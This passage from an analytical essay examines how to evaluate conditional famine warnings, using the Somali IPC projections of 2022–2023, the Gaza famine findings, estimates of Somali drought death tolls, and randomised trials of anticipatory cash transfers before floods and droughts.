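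One assumption was that food aid would fall sharply. Under the plans the IPC's committee reviewed, aid would reach 62% of people in Baidoa district in October, but only 16% in November and 13% in December. In Burhakaba, coverage would fall from 64% to 6%. Funding was running out, and fighting and poor access made it hard for WFP to deliver food instead of cash.

The number of people receiving food aid in Baidoa had nearly doubled between April and July, from 210,000 to 380,000, yet conditions had continued to deteriorate. The committee concluded that aid had kept many people from the most extreme hunger without reversing the trend. This made famine after a cut in aid more plausible, but it also suggested that restoring aid to its July level might not be enough.

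One committee member disagreed about the displaced people in Baidoa. Their death rate was 1.1 per 10,000 per day and would have to nearly double to reach the famine threshold of 2. About two-thirds of the recorded deaths were from suspected cholera, and that outbreak was subsiding. Displaced people also had better access to clinics and clean water than people in the countryside. The member thought the famine thresholds for food and malnutrition would probably be crossed, but considered such a rise in deaths implausible without a deadly new outbreak.

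In December the IPC's committee, with the same six members, compared the September scenario with events.

| Assumption in September | Finding in December | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Food aid falls to 13–16% of people in Baidoa and 6% in Burhakaba in the last two months | Aid reaches 94% in Baidoa and 105% in Burhakaba over the quarter | No |
| Rains fail for a fifth season | Rains are below average, but less severely than forecast | Partly |
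| Food prices stay very high and continue to rise | Prices stabilise at a high level, except for water | Partly |
| 30,000–40,000 displaced people a month reach Baidoa, with a late spike | Arrivals peak around September, then level off | Probably not |
| Cholera and measles continue, perhaps with new surges | Measles kills many people and cholera cases rise slightly | Yes |

The aid figures are rough. Coverage above 100% means recorded recipients outnumbered the estimated population, and the quarter still had a month left. Even so, the gap between 13% and 94% is far too large to be a counting error.

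The committee found that no famine threshold had been passed. Among rural people, acute malnutrition had fallen from 24.9% of young children in July to 19.3% in October, and the death rate from 1.69 to 1.16. Among displaced people in Baidoa, malnutrition had fallen from 28.6% to 21.2%, but the death rate had risen from 1.11 to 1.84.

The dissenting member was therefore right that the death rate would stay below 2, but only just. The new outbreak that the member had named as an exception did occur, with measles accounting for 60% of deaths reported in the October survey, up from 14% in July. The survey's margin of error ran from 1.24 to 2.73, so the true death rate may have been above the threshold. The death rate for children under five was 4.86, which FEWS NET counted as a breach of the separate threshold of 4 for that age group. But malnutrition was still well below 30%, so the group did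 not meet all the conditions for famine.

### Why the absence of famine is hard to interpret

Two of the main assumptions were wrong. Aid was far more plentiful and the rains were less bad than expected. Either change alone might have prevented famine, or both might have been needed, and one season's data isn't enough to tell which.

The timing of the surveys is another problem. Surveyors collected the data in October and asked about deaths over the previous 60 days. Under the September plans, aid would have continued through October and collapsed in November, and the committee had expected the worst towards the end of the year. Cancelling the November cut could therefore have changed little of what the surveys measured.

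The surveys may also have missed some of the people in the worst condition. The committee suspected that rural malnutrition had fallen partly because families were taking their weakest children to Baidoa for help. In Baidoa, the surveyors used the list of sites from July, which left out the newest settlements. Within the surveyed sites, malnutrition was about 24% among children who had arrived in the past few months and 19.5% among those who had been there longer.

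It is also unclear how much of the extra aid came because of the projection. FEWS NET's *As deaths continue to accumulate despite assistance* (2022) credits the September warnings with a significant increase. But according to its *Somalia expected to avert Famine, but the risk of Famine remains credible* (2023), the number of people receiving food aid had already grown from two million a month in early 2022 to three million in the second quarter, and averaged 5.5 million from July. Much of the increase therefore came before the September projection, though earlier warnings may have encouraged it. The projection is more likely to have helped prevent the steep drop in aid planned for November, though donors might have found the money anyway.

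### The second projection, for April to June 2023

The danger seemed only to have been postponed. In December 2022, the IPC's working group projected famine for April to June 2023 among rural people in Baidoa and Burhakaba and among displaced people in Baidoa and Mogadishu. Aid was again due to run out. FEWS NET expected the number of people receiving aid across Somalia to fall by 60–80% by April, from 5.8 million a month.

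The Famine Review Committee declined to endorse this projection. Forecasters gave a 62% chance of a poor rainy season but could not say how poor, and funding, prices, displacement and epidemics were all uncertain. The committee said the working group could still publish if it stated and quantified its assumptions. It also warned that famine was a strong possibility if aid, especially for health, water and sanitation, did not expand.

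By the end of February, analysts no longer thought famine the most likely outcome. FEWS NET gave several reasons:

- Food aid had reached 4–5 million people a month from November to January, nearly 1.5 million of them in Mogadishu and Bay, the region that includes Baidoa and Burhakaba.
- Rainfall in Baidoa had been 20% below average, compared with 55% below in the same season a year earlier.
- The January harvest was 32% below average, after three seasons at 50–60% below.
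- Sorghum and maize in two southern markets cost 10,500–13,000 shillings a kilo, down from around 19,500 in July.

Expected aid for the spring had not changed very much, although FEWS NET gave aid the most prominence in explaining the improved outlook. Cutting the number of recipients by 60–80% from 5.8 million would have left 1.2–2.3 million by April. In February, analysts expected an average of 2.7 million from April to June, and FEWS NET (2023) expected the number to fall to 1.1 million by June. The outlook must have improved largely because families were entering the season better off, with more food in store and lower prices. Earlier aid had helped with this, since people had used cash transfers to pay off debts and buy seed.

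FSNAU's *Large scale, multi-sectoral assistance will likely avert Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2023) gave a narrower warning that famine was still possible in Burhakaba and among displaced people in Baidoa and Mogadishu if the rains were much worse than forecast and aid failed to reach the most vulnerable. No famine classification followed. Some of the December projection's assumptions had stopped holding before the period it covered began, so the outcome is not a fair test of it.

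### Floods that did not come

The Somali warnings of 2026 depended more on the weather. In June, FEWS NET saw a credible risk of famine in large parts of southern and central Somalia if floods matched those of 1997 or 2019, but thought floods like those of 2023 were more likely. In September, the IPC found a risk of famine among displaced people in Baidoa if floods and displacement were more severe than expected. The IPC withdrew that finding in November because severe floods had not come, though it still classified the group in Phase 4.

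An evaluator can check an assumption like this from rain gauges, river levels and satellite images. The check is easier when forecasters compare possible floods with those of particular years, because everyone can then agree on what would count as a comparable flood. The forecasters had correctly said that extreme floods were not the most likely outcome.

Evaluators can also record how much aid arrived, as the committee did in 2022. But a warning can affect aid, though not rainfall, so aid that the forecasters had not expected may have arrived because of the warning. Projections count only aid that is already planned, so the aid assumption describes what will happen if donors don't change their plans. An evaluator should check whether it described those plans correctly, and not mark it wrong because donors later sent more.

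This difference also affects what evaluators can learn from many warnings. They could collect the cases in which analysts forecast famine if the rains failed, and keep only those in which the rains did fail. Warnings don't affect the weather, so these cases are a fair sample of what happens after failed rains, given whatever aid was sent. If evaluators instead keep the cases in which aid fell as assumed, most will be places that donors ignored or could not reach, like southern Somalia in 2011.

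Few warnings depend on the weather alone. According to FSNAU, the risk in Baidoa in 2026 was especially high if aid also remained too small. An earlier warning that year, for Burhakaba, had three conditions, according to ARY News: failed rains, soaring food prices and less aid than expected. More than 37% of young children there were already acutely malnourished, above the famine threshold for that measure. Warnings with more conditions can be tested less often, because all the conditions are less likely to occur together.

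### Scoring a conditional forecast in parts

A conditional forecast contains several claims, and an evaluator can score some of them even when others remain untested. Let A be the event that aid falls away as planned, and F the event of famine. The overall chance of famine is

P(F) = P(A) × P(F if A) + P(not A) × P(F if not A).

Suppose analysts put the chance that aid falls away at 70%, the chance of famine if it does at 60%, and the chance of famine if it doesn't at 5%. The overall chance of famine is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5%. If aid then continues and no famine comes, the result is consistent with the 5% estimate and provides some evidence about the 70% estimate, but none about the 60% estimate, which donors most needed when they decided whether to pay.

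Checking the assumptions separately also prevents an evaluator from expecting too much of a "most likely scenario". If a scenario depends on six independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of holding, all six will hold only 26% of the time. The true figure would usually be higher because real assumptions tend to be linked. Drought, for example, both raises prices and displaces people. Even so, a careful analyst will often see part of the scenario fail.

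An evaluator could also rerun the forecast by giving analysts who didn't know the outcome the actual rainfall, prices and aid, and asking them to project the phase again. If they now got it right, the original error probably came from the assumptions about these conditions; if not, the error would be in their reasoning about how rain, prices and aid affect hunger. For Baidoa, this would test whether analysts understood what happens when 94% of people receive aid, but not when 13% do.

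Such a replay needs assumptions precise enough to check. In September 2022, the working group assumed a percentage for aid in each month, but for conflict it assumed only a probable increase. The IPC's committee later told the group to track rainfall, aid, prices, access, displacement and groundwater, and to update its projections as they changed. Groundwater was not on the group's original list of assumptions, even though Baidoa was at risk of running short of water, so a check of only the listed assumptions would have missed groundwater.

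### Gaza: disputed assumptions and disputed outcomes

In Gaza, people disagreed even about the facts needed for such a check. In March 2024, during Israel's war with Hamas, the IPC projected that famine would begin in northern Gaza by the end of May. It assumed that the fighting would continue and very little aid would get through. In June, the Famine Review Committee found that the available evidence did not show a famine. More food had entered the north than the projection had assumed, and health and nutrition services had expanded. As in Baidoa, a central assumption had failed, so the absence of famine did not show what would have happened if that assumption had held. Critics nevertheless took the June finding as proof that the March projection had been alarmist.

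It was hard to establish how much food had arrived. FEWS NET concluded that famine was possible, if not likely, in northern Gaza from April. The Famine Review Committee did not find the evidence strong enough to support this conclusion, partly because FEWS NET's estimate of the food supply left out some commercial and privately contracted deliveries.

In 2025 the conditions came much closer to those the warning assumed. Israel stopped all supplies from entering Gaza in early March. In mid-May, while the blockade was still total, the IPC warned that the whole territory was at risk of famine if the military operation expanded and the blockade continued. About a week later Israel began to let in aid, but far less than people needed. The fighting intensified, and in August the IPC found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. If that finding was right, it supports the forecasters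 more strongly than anything in the Somali record since 2011.

Israel rejected the finding and accused the IPC of halving the threshold for child malnutrition from 30% to 15%, relying on data from sources linked to Hamas, and declaring famine when recorded deaths were far below the required rate. The IPC replied that it had not changed its rules. The 30% threshold applies to children's weight for height, while the 15% threshold applies to the circumference of their upper arms, which is easier to measure in a war. The IPC had long allowed analysts to use arm measurements, alongside other evidence, when they had no survey of weight and height.

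The 2022 Somali surveys included both measures, and they show that the thresholds of 30% by weight for height and 15% by arm circumference are not equivalent. In July, 24.9% of rural children in Baidoa and Burhakaba were malnourished by weight for height and 28.8% by arm circumference, so the group would have met only the arm threshold. Among displaced children in Mogadishu in October, the figures were 24.5% and 11.0%. At that ratio, a group could reach the weight threshold and still fall short of the arm threshold. The critics are right that the choice of measure can change the result, but using arm circumference doesn't always make famine easier to declare. Meeting the arm threshold is also not enough by itself, since the committee kept rural Baidoa and Burhakaba in Phase 4 in July 2022.

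The objection about deaths is harder to resolve. The recorded number could have been low because few people were dying of hunger, or because hospitals and officials could no longer record most hunger deaths. The IPC took the second view and inferred from partial evidence that the death rate had passed the threshold.

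## Counting deaths after the crisis

Officials record only some of the deaths in Somalia, as in wartime Gaza, and Somalia last held a census in 1975. Researchers have still estimated how many people died in each of Somalia's major droughts since 2010. An evaluator can compare these estimates with the warnings instead of relying only on later phase classifications.

### From a death rate to a death toll

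The researchers estimate *excess deaths*, the deaths above the number expected without the crisis:

excess deaths = (observed death rate − expected death rate) × people × days.

Suppose that during a drought the death rate among one million people is 0.45 per 10,000 per day for 180 days, compared with an expected rate of 0.35. The difference of 0.10 means 10 extra deaths a day, or 1,800 in all. If the correct expected rate was 0.40, the total is only 900.

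The observed death rate comes from household surveys. Aid agencies run these mainly to measure malnutrition, but interviewers often also ask who has recently joined the household, left it or died. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) pooled surveys in which a typical household had 5.3 members and the questions typically covered the previous 93 days. With those figures, a survey of 600 households would find about 10 deaths if the rate was 0.35 per 10,000 people per day and 13 if it was 0.45. Chance can easily produce a difference of three deaths, so researchers have to combine many surveys.

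Many districts go months without a survey, so researchers fill these gaps with a statistical model. They collect data that exist for most districts and months, such as measles cases and admissions for malnutrition, and work out how these relate to death rates where surveys took place. They then use that relationship to estimate death rates everywhere else. To turn death rates into numbers of deaths, they also need population figures, which are uncertain too. Estimates of Somalia's population between 2013 and 2018 differed by up to 3.5 million, out of a total of about 12 to 13.5 million.

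Researchers can test how well a model fills gaps in survey data by leaving some surveys out when fitting it. Warsame, Frison and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective estimation of mortality in Somalia, 2014-2018*, left out a fifth of theirs. The model predicted 227 deaths in those surveys, which had recorded 223. It was less accurate for young children, predicting 90 deaths where the surveys had recorded 74. Neither result tests the death rate expected without the drought, because no survey can measure it.

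A model can also miss causes of death that its data don't cover. Ouchtar and colleagues found no excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, although some of the same researchers had earlier used satellite images of cemeteries to estimate 4,000–11,000 excess deaths in Mogadishu during the first wave. The surveys had shown no obvious rise either, and the model's inputs (drought, malnutrition, measles and malaria) would not be expected to change much with COVID-19.

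### The Somali death tolls

In *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, Checchi and Robinson (2013) estimated 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, or 4.6% of the population of the area studied. About half were children under five. Later papers give the total as 256,000. Excess deaths began in October 2010, nine months before the UN declared famine, and also occurred in places where the UN never declared famine.

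Warsame and colleagues estimated 44,700 excess deaths for the 2017–2018 drought. They could use only 91 of the 201 surveys they obtained, mainly because many of the others covered livelihood zones that crossed district boundaries. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* (Warsame, Frison and Checchi, 2023), a journal version published three years later, gave the same estimate.

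The next count came much faster. *From insight to action*, published in March 2023 by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, UNICEF and WHO, estimated 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, half of them among young children. The report drew on 238 surveys.

By January 2025 the estimate was 71,100 excess deaths from January 2022 to June 2024, according to UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related "excess" deaths may have occurred* (2025). Ouchtar and colleagues published the full study in October 2026. They used 496 surveys, after matching each part of the livelihood-zone surveys to its district. They estimated 36,200 excess deaths in 2022, 38,500 in 2023 and −3,600 in the first half of 2024, when the model estimated fewer deaths than expected. A separate household survey by IMPACT Initiatives (2025) found a national death rate of just 0.24 per 10,000 people per day in 2024,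 which is consistent with the finding that the excess had ended.

| Period | Study | Published | Surveys | Main estimate | With other expected rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2010–Apr 2012 | Checchi and Robinson | May 2013 | 205 | 258,000 | 143,000–273,000 |
| 2017–2018 | Warsame and colleagues | Jan 2020 | 91 | 44,700 | 19,400–163,800 |
| 2022 | LSHTM, UNICEF and WHO | Mar 2023 | 238 | 43,000 | 24,200 |
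| Jan 2017–June 2019 | Ouchtar and colleagues | Oct 2026 | 496 | 79,600 | – |
| Jan 2022–June 2024 | Ouchtar and colleagues | Oct 2026 | 496 | 71,100 | 104,700 |

The estimated death toll for the drought that began in 2017 rose from 44,700 to 79,600 when researchers recalculated it. The new estimate covers six more months, but the extra months are unlikely to explain most of the increase, because deaths in the old estimate were already falling in 2018. The surveys, the model and the expected death rate had also changed.

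Estimates by age are even less stable. UNICEF reported that about 40% of the 71,100 deaths were among children under five, while Ouchtar and colleagues put the share at 91%. They use separate models for deaths among children and deaths at all ages, so the results can be inconsistent. For early 2024, they estimated 10,100 excess deaths among young children but 3,600 fewer deaths than expected in the whole population, which would mean 13,700 fewer than expected among everyone else. They acknowledge that using separate models may exaggerate the share of deaths among children.

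### How much the expected rate matters

Checchi and Robinson tried three ways of setting the expected death rate. In the one they preferred, they ran their model as if food had stayed as affordable as before the crisis and the epidemics linked to malnutrition had not happened. This gave an estimate of 258,000 deaths, with a statistical margin of 244,000 to 273,000. The other two methods gave higher expected rates, with which the toll could be as low as 143,000. The statistical margin does not cover the choice of method, so it can leave out most of the uncertainty in a death toll.

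The range for 2017–2018 is even wider, from 19,400 deaths with a higher expected death rate to 163,800 with a lower one. Warsame and colleagues' most likely scenario sets malnutrition admissions, measles, malaria and armed conflict to typical levels for 2014–2016, and assumes that drought displaced nobody. The lowest expected rate assumes no measles, no new displacement and only a quarter of the actual conflict in Somalia. That scenario removes much of the war as well as the drought, so 163,800 is hard to interpret as the toll of the drought.

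Models that estimate deaths well in districts without surveys can also be poor guides to a hypothetical year. In the 2017–2018 model, districts with more recorded malaria had fewer deaths, perhaps because mosquitoes need rain, or because people who get a malaria diagnosis can reach a clinic. Recorded malaria can still help predict deaths in a district without a survey, but the researchers had to assume less malaria to construct a scenario with more deaths.

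Ouchtar and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the expected death rate from quieter periods. They estimated 71,100 deaths using the rate from January 2015 to July 2016, and 104,700 using the rate from January 2020 to July 2021. The lower toll means that the death rate was only about 0.04 per 10,000 people per day above the expected rate, in a population of 18.9 million over 30 months. Changing the expected rate by 0.01 would change the toll by about 17,000.

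The March 2023 report had also compared an earlier quiet period with a later one, but there the later one gave the lower toll, 24,200 instead of 43,000. The results may have reversed because the later period in that report included 2019. Ouchtar and colleagues count the first half of 2019 as part of the previous drought, and including drought months would raise the expected death rate.

### The forecast for early 2023

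The March 2023 report also forecast deaths from January to June of that year under three scenarios. In the static scenario, the model's inputs stayed at their average for the previous six months. In the optimistic one, they fell steadily, and the national death rate dropped to 0.33 per 10,000 people per day by June. In the pessimistic one, they rose, and the death rate rose to 0.43. The report forecast 18,100 to 34,200 drought-related deaths over the six months, and also gave a figure of 135 a day, or about 24,400 in total.

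In *Somalia drought deaths ‘could exceed’ 2017-18 levels, forecasts show*, LSHTM promised later estimates for the six months it had forecast. Ouchtar and colleagues give 38,500 deaths for the whole of 2023 but don't report the first half separately. The forecast range would be right if between 47% and 89% of those deaths occurred by the end of June. This is plausible because excess deaths had stopped by early 2024 and had probably begun to fall before then.

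The later estimate is too uncertain to confirm the forecast. Its 95% interval for 2023 runs from 2,500 to 65,600 deaths, so the toll for the first half of the year could have been far below the forecast range. The forecast and the estimate also aren't independent, because some of the same researchers produced both, with similar methods and overlapping data.

An evaluator should also ask which scenario came closest to what happened. WHO's *Technical Programme Update* (2023) reported that drought conditions continued to improve in the first quarter, which favours the optimistic scenario and the low end of the range. Half of the 2023 toll would be 19,250, close to that scenario's 18,100. But Ouchtar and colleagues estimate slightly more excess deaths in 2023 than in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a steadily falling death rate. Deaths tend to lag drought conditions by a few months, which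 may explain some of the discrepancy.

The warning that the drought could be deadlier than the one in 2017–2018 is just as hard to score. The estimate of 71,100 deaths is higher than the older estimate of 44,700 for 2017–2018 but lower than the recount of 79,600. The recount is the fairer comparison because it comes from the same study as the 71,100 figure. Given the margins of error, the two droughts may well have been equally deadly. LSHTM, UNICEF and WHO had cautioned that their scenarios were for planning and were not predictions.

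### What death counts add to the record of warnings

Somalia had no famine classification in 2022 or 2023, yet the drought probably killed tens of thousands of people. Between January 2022 and June 2024, the highest average death rate in any district was 0.99 per 10,000 per day, about half the famine threshold for deaths. But averages can hide worse conditions, and Ouchtar and colleagues cite a rate of 2.3, above the threshold, among people newly displaced to camps in Mogadishu.

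LSHTM, UNICEF and WHO concluded that most drought deaths occurred among the many people in Phases 3 and 4, rather than in the small areas in Phase 5. Suppose 100,000 people have a death rate of 2 per 10,000 per day for 90 days, instead of an expected 0.35, which amounts to about 1,500 excess deaths. If the rate rises by only 0.05 among 10 million people over the same 90 days, there are 4,500 excess deaths. An evaluator who records only whether famine occurred will miss most of these deaths, and may dismiss a warning as a false alarm even though the crisis killed many people.

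Death counts could also show whether forecasters identified the right places. Warsame and colleagues found that regional excess death rates in 2017–2018 broadly matched the IPC's projections from early 2017. However, they judged the match by eye, and most of the surveys they used came from FSNAU, which also helps produce the projections. The regional estimates may also be too unreliable for this test. Warsame and colleagues estimated that overall death rates were highest in Gedo and Lower Juba, while Ouchtar and colleagues' recount found the highest rates in Banadir, Sanaag and Bay.

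Death counts usually come too late to help forecasters correct the next few projections. The first two Somali studies each appeared 13 months after the period they covered. FEWS NET would normally publish three or four full outlooks in that time. The count for 2022 took less than three months, but Ouchtar and colleagues have since lowered it from 43,000 to 36,200. Forecasters can still learn from a late count before the next drought if researchers don't revise it too much.

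An evaluator of a warning also needs to know how many deaths the aid prevented, which excess death counts don't measure. Researchers compare a drought in which aid arrived with a period without a drought, but they would need to compare it with the same drought without the aid. In the example of one million people, the observed rate was 0.45 and the expected rate was 0.35, which gives 1,800 excess deaths regardless of what the rate would have been without aid. The aid prevented no deaths if that rate would also have been 0.45, and 6,300 if it would have been 0.80.

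Researchers could try to estimate what the death rate would have been without aid by setting aid to zero in their models, but they would need good records of who received it. Checchi and Robinson's model included the availability of aid, though they wanted more detailed data. Warsame and colleagues considered several measures of aid, including the share of people receiving food, but used none of them in their final model. Ouchtar and colleagues could not get reliable data on food aid, cash transfers or vaccination.

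## Trials of aid sent before a disaster

If agencies choose at random who gets aid early, they can measure its effect without reconstructing years later who received it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a clear difference afterwards is probably due to the aid. Researchers have run such trials of anticipatory action (aid sent before a disaster) in several countries since 2020, mostly with cash. Where they could not randomise, they have looked for comparison groups that arose by accident.

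These studies measure how much it helps to act on a forecast, but they don't test the forecast's accuracy. Suppose a trigger releases money for 100 villages, a random 50 get it at once, and a flood then reaches all 100. The trial measures how early cash affects flooded people. Its result would be the same even if, in each of the previous ten years, the trigger had released money and no flood had followed.

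If the other 50 villages never get cash, the trial measures the effect of receiving it at all, but if they get the same amount later, it measures the effect of timing.

| Place and disaster | Early cash compared with | Who waited or went without | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2020 flood | No cash | Households without a working account at one mobile-money company | 5 months after the cash |
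| Mongolia, 2020–21 winter | No cash | Herders chosen at random | 7 months after the winter, on average |
| Niger, 2021–22 drought | Cash in the hungry season, or all year | Chosen at random | 9 months after the hungry season |
| Nigeria, 2022 flood | Cash after the flood | Households chosen at random | 5 weeks after the late cash |
| Nepal, 2022 flood | Cash 6 weeks after the peak | Villages chosen at random | 8 months after the peak |
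| Bangladesh, 2024 flood | Cash 1 or 2 months after the peak | Villages chosen at random | Under 3 months after the peak |
| Somalia, 2024–25 drought | No cash | Households outside the programme | 2025 |

### Cash before floods

In July 2020, WFP sent cash to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, mostly a few days before one of the longest floods in decades peaked. There was no time to organise a randomised trial, so Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, compared 6,803 households selected for payment with 2,235 from the same aid lists that were not. They could make this comparison because WFP had hired only one of the country's 16 mobile-money companies, bKash. WFP reached 38,000 households on the lists by phone, but could pay only those with a working bKash account.

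Each payment was worth about two weeks' food. Ten to twelve weeks later, children had eaten three meals the previous day in about 84% of the paid households and 80% of the others. Average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 2.4 in the paid households and 2.0 in the others. Paid households were also more likely to have moved their livestock to safety before the peak (21% against 17%). Adults' diets were not clearly better.

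The largest effect comes from a smaller survey five months after the flood. About 29% of households that received no cash recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood, compared with about 11% of those that did, a reduction of 62%. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), put the reduction at 36%. The smaller survey also found much better diets among adults in households that received cash, although the larger survey had found almost no difference two months earlier. Two weeks' food money is unlikely to have such a delayed effect. The cash recipients in the smaller survey were a new sample and may have been better off to begin with.

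The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the whole comparison. Paid households had slightly more schooling, and without a survey from before the flood, it is unclear whether they also had more money. Accounts go dormant after six months without use, so households with working accounts may have been handling more cash. Unpaid households may also have been disappointed, since WFP had phoned them about a possible payment and some of their neighbours then got one. That disappointment could explain part of the gap in life satisfaction.

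*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised when households in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh received cash. Each household got the same sum, $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. Households paid early had Food Consumption Scores 2.4% higher than those still waiting, and relied 6.8% less on measures such as skipping meals. Their life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their score for anxiety and depression was 0.10 standard deviations lower.

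Once the next group had received its cash, the differences in food and mental health disappeared. The researchers conclude that early cash is a clear gain, because the households that got it were better off for some weeks and no worse off later. The evidence for this is better in Bangladesh, where interviewers visited each group about two weeks after its payment. They also visited a third group that was still waiting for cash, and found that the early households were eating better than this group six weeks after the early payment.

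In Nepal, the second survey came about six weeks after the late payment and could have missed a short-lived improvement. The late group also spent about $15 more on things other than food, mostly house repairs. The first survey did not cover this spending, so nobody knows whether the early group had done its repairs sooner.

In Nepal, the "early" cash started to arrive two days after the flood peaked, so the results are evidence for paying quickly, which an agency could do without a forecast. In Bangladesh, the cash arrived two days before the peak, but no villages received it two days after the peak for comparison, so the trial can't separate the value of the forecast from the value of speed.

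*Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with smallholders in a part of north-east Nigeria that has both floods and armed conflict. Half of the 1,450 households got about $400 in late July 2022, before the flood, and the rest got the same amount in November. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023), the early group took more precautions, such as stockpiling food and harvesting early, and invested more in livestock and farm equipment. They were also less likely to cut meals or sell assets. But the trial found no significant effect on food security, other spending or well-being.

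That null result is weak evidence against early cash. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, the late payment came about two months behind schedule because the floods lasted so long. The final survey followed within weeks, so it compared people who had just received $400 with people who had received it more than four months earlier. No survey took place between August and October, when only the early group had the money and any benefit to its diet was probably largest.

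The trial also cannot show how much the cash helped overall. The share of households with acceptable diets rose from just over a third in April and May to about 94% in December, but it rose in both groups, and the harvest may have caused much of the increase.

### Drought and extreme winters

Drought is closer to the problem of famine warning because hunger follows months after the rains fail. Niger's government uses a satellite-based index of whether crops have had enough water. It releases cash if the index is 10% below its long-term median at the end of the growing season, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. By then the drought has happened, but how much hunger it will cause is still uncertain.

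In *The Earlier the Better?*, Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025) randomised the timing of this cash. One group got large payments before the lean season, the months when last year's food runs out. Another got them during the lean season, as is usual, and a third got smaller payments throughout the year. Large early payments improved households' welfare before and during the lean season more than the usual response did, and tended to improve it more than the year-round payments did. The advantage did not last beyond the lean season. Early cash changed when people borrowed, but had no visible effect on how they earned a living.

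An older trial in Niger, described by the charity Concern Worldwide, had a more discouraging result. Poor families received the same total amount of aid, starting in either April or June. The earlier start temporarily improved food security before the lean season but did not reduce acute malnutrition among young children. Acute malnutrition is one of the three conditions that define famine, and better diets may not prevent it where children are often ill.

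In Mongolia, 381 herding households received cash before the worst of the harsh winter of 2020–21, according to People in Need's *Impact evaluation study on early action cash transfers* (2021). The transfers averaged $236, according to *Anticipatory humanitarian cash transfers in the context of weather disasters* (Kraehnert, Mogge and Roeckert, 2025). *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* (Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert, 2025) found no significant effect across the whole sample. Among households that had started with small herds, however, those that received cash ended up with more animals and ate more of their own livestock products. It makes sense that $236 would matter more to a poorer family, but effects found in part of a small sample need to be replicated before an agency relies on them.

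Results can differ even between analyses of the same experiment. Fluhrer (2023) found that the cash given to Mongolian herders made them more likely to insure their livestock the following year. Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues (2026), including Fluhrer, combined household surveys with insurance records and found an effect close to zero.

The Somali study took place in Baidoa, one of the two districts where analysts had projected famine in 2022. Niazi, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help?*, followed 1,635 households through three surveys. They compared how much conditions changed in households with and without the cash, after weighting the households to make the groups more alike. Because they did not randomise, the comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

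By the second survey, the measure of food consumption had improved by 33 percentage points more among recipients, and crop losses were 7 points lower. The food gains then faded. The reduction in people moving away grew from 5 points to 12, and livestock deaths did not change significantly. The food effect is much larger than in Nepal and Bangladesh, where the first survey also compared people who had received cash with people who had not yet received it. Differences between the groups may therefore have contributed to the effect.

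These studies are too small to show whether early aid prevents deaths. Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 households, or about 5,000 people, and the death rate is 1 per 10,000 per day, the lower limit for Phase 4. About 45 people would die in the comparison group over 90 days. If early aid prevented a fifth of these deaths, the difference would be nine deaths, which chance alone could easily produce.

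### The cost of acting in vain

In all seven cases, a disaster followed the warning or had already begun. Agencies call it *acting in vain* when they send aid because of a forecast and the disaster doesn't come. Trials have seldom measured what this costs.

The trials in Nepal and Bangladesh also left out the main advantage of waiting, which is that an agency can see who was flooded and pay only them. Christian and colleagues chose all the recipients before the flood, including those who would be paid late, so late cash was no better targeted than early cash. They point out that their results do not cover targeting errors.

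A simple rule shows which missing number matters most. Suppose an agency can afford to pay a fixed number of households. Let E be the benefit of early cash to a household that is then flooded, W the benefit of waiting and paying a household known to have been flooded, and N the benefit of early cash to a household that stays dry. If a share q of the early recipients are flooded, acting early does more good when qE + (1 − q)N > W. When E is greater than W and W is greater than N, this means

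q > (W − N) / (E − N).

If E is 10, W is 7 and N is 4, acting early is better only if more than half of the early recipients are flooded. If N is 6, the threshold falls to a quarter. Trials that compare early with late cash estimate the gap between E and W, but this calculation also needs N.

Pople and colleagues argue that cash sent ahead of a disaster that never comes still does some good, because it goes to poor people, who mostly spend it on food. This is plausible. Mogge and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the cash in Mongolia depended on how severe the local winter was, which is at least consistent with the argument. But their study found no average effect in the full sample, so it was not a sensitive test for differences within it.

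N could also be lower than the value of the cash alone. Nigerian households that received early cash were more likely to harvest early or leave their homes, which is sensible before a flood but leaves them worse off if none comes. People who do this and then see no flood may ignore the next warning, an effect that a trial of a single flood can't measure.

Acting in vain is a larger risk with famine projections than with river floods. The Jamuna forecasts were very accurate five days ahead, whereas hunger projections reach months ahead. Seyffer and colleagues describe several plans that use hunger projections to trigger aid. The Red Cross federation's plan for Zimbabwe starts with El Niño forecasts and then calls for action on food security if FEWS NET projects Phase 4. A 2024 plan for Somalia requires both a severe drought forecast and a bad hunger projection. Requiring both should reduce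 false alarms, but it makes a crisis caused by something other than drought easier to miss. Fewer than half of the Phase 4 projections for Somalia matched the later assessment, but aid may have prevented some of the projected emergencies, so it is uncertain how often an agency acted in vain.

### Trials that could measure it

The simplest improvement would be to finish the trial even when the disaster doesn't come. If researchers randomise villages as soon as a trigger is reached and carry out every planned survey regardless, false alarms will provide estimates of N. The researchers need funding that doesn't depend on a disaster occurring.

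Randomising among areas close to the trigger would produce such cases more often. Suppose an agency normally acts when the chance of a flood is above 50%. It takes 200 villages with forecasts between 40% and 60% and sends cash to 100 of them, chosen at random. Floods then hit about half the villages in each group. These invented figures give the share of households with an adequate diet a month later.

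| | Flooded villages | Dry villages |
|---|---|---|
| Early cash | 60% | 75% |
| No cash | 45% | 70% |
| Gain from cash | 15 points | 5 points |

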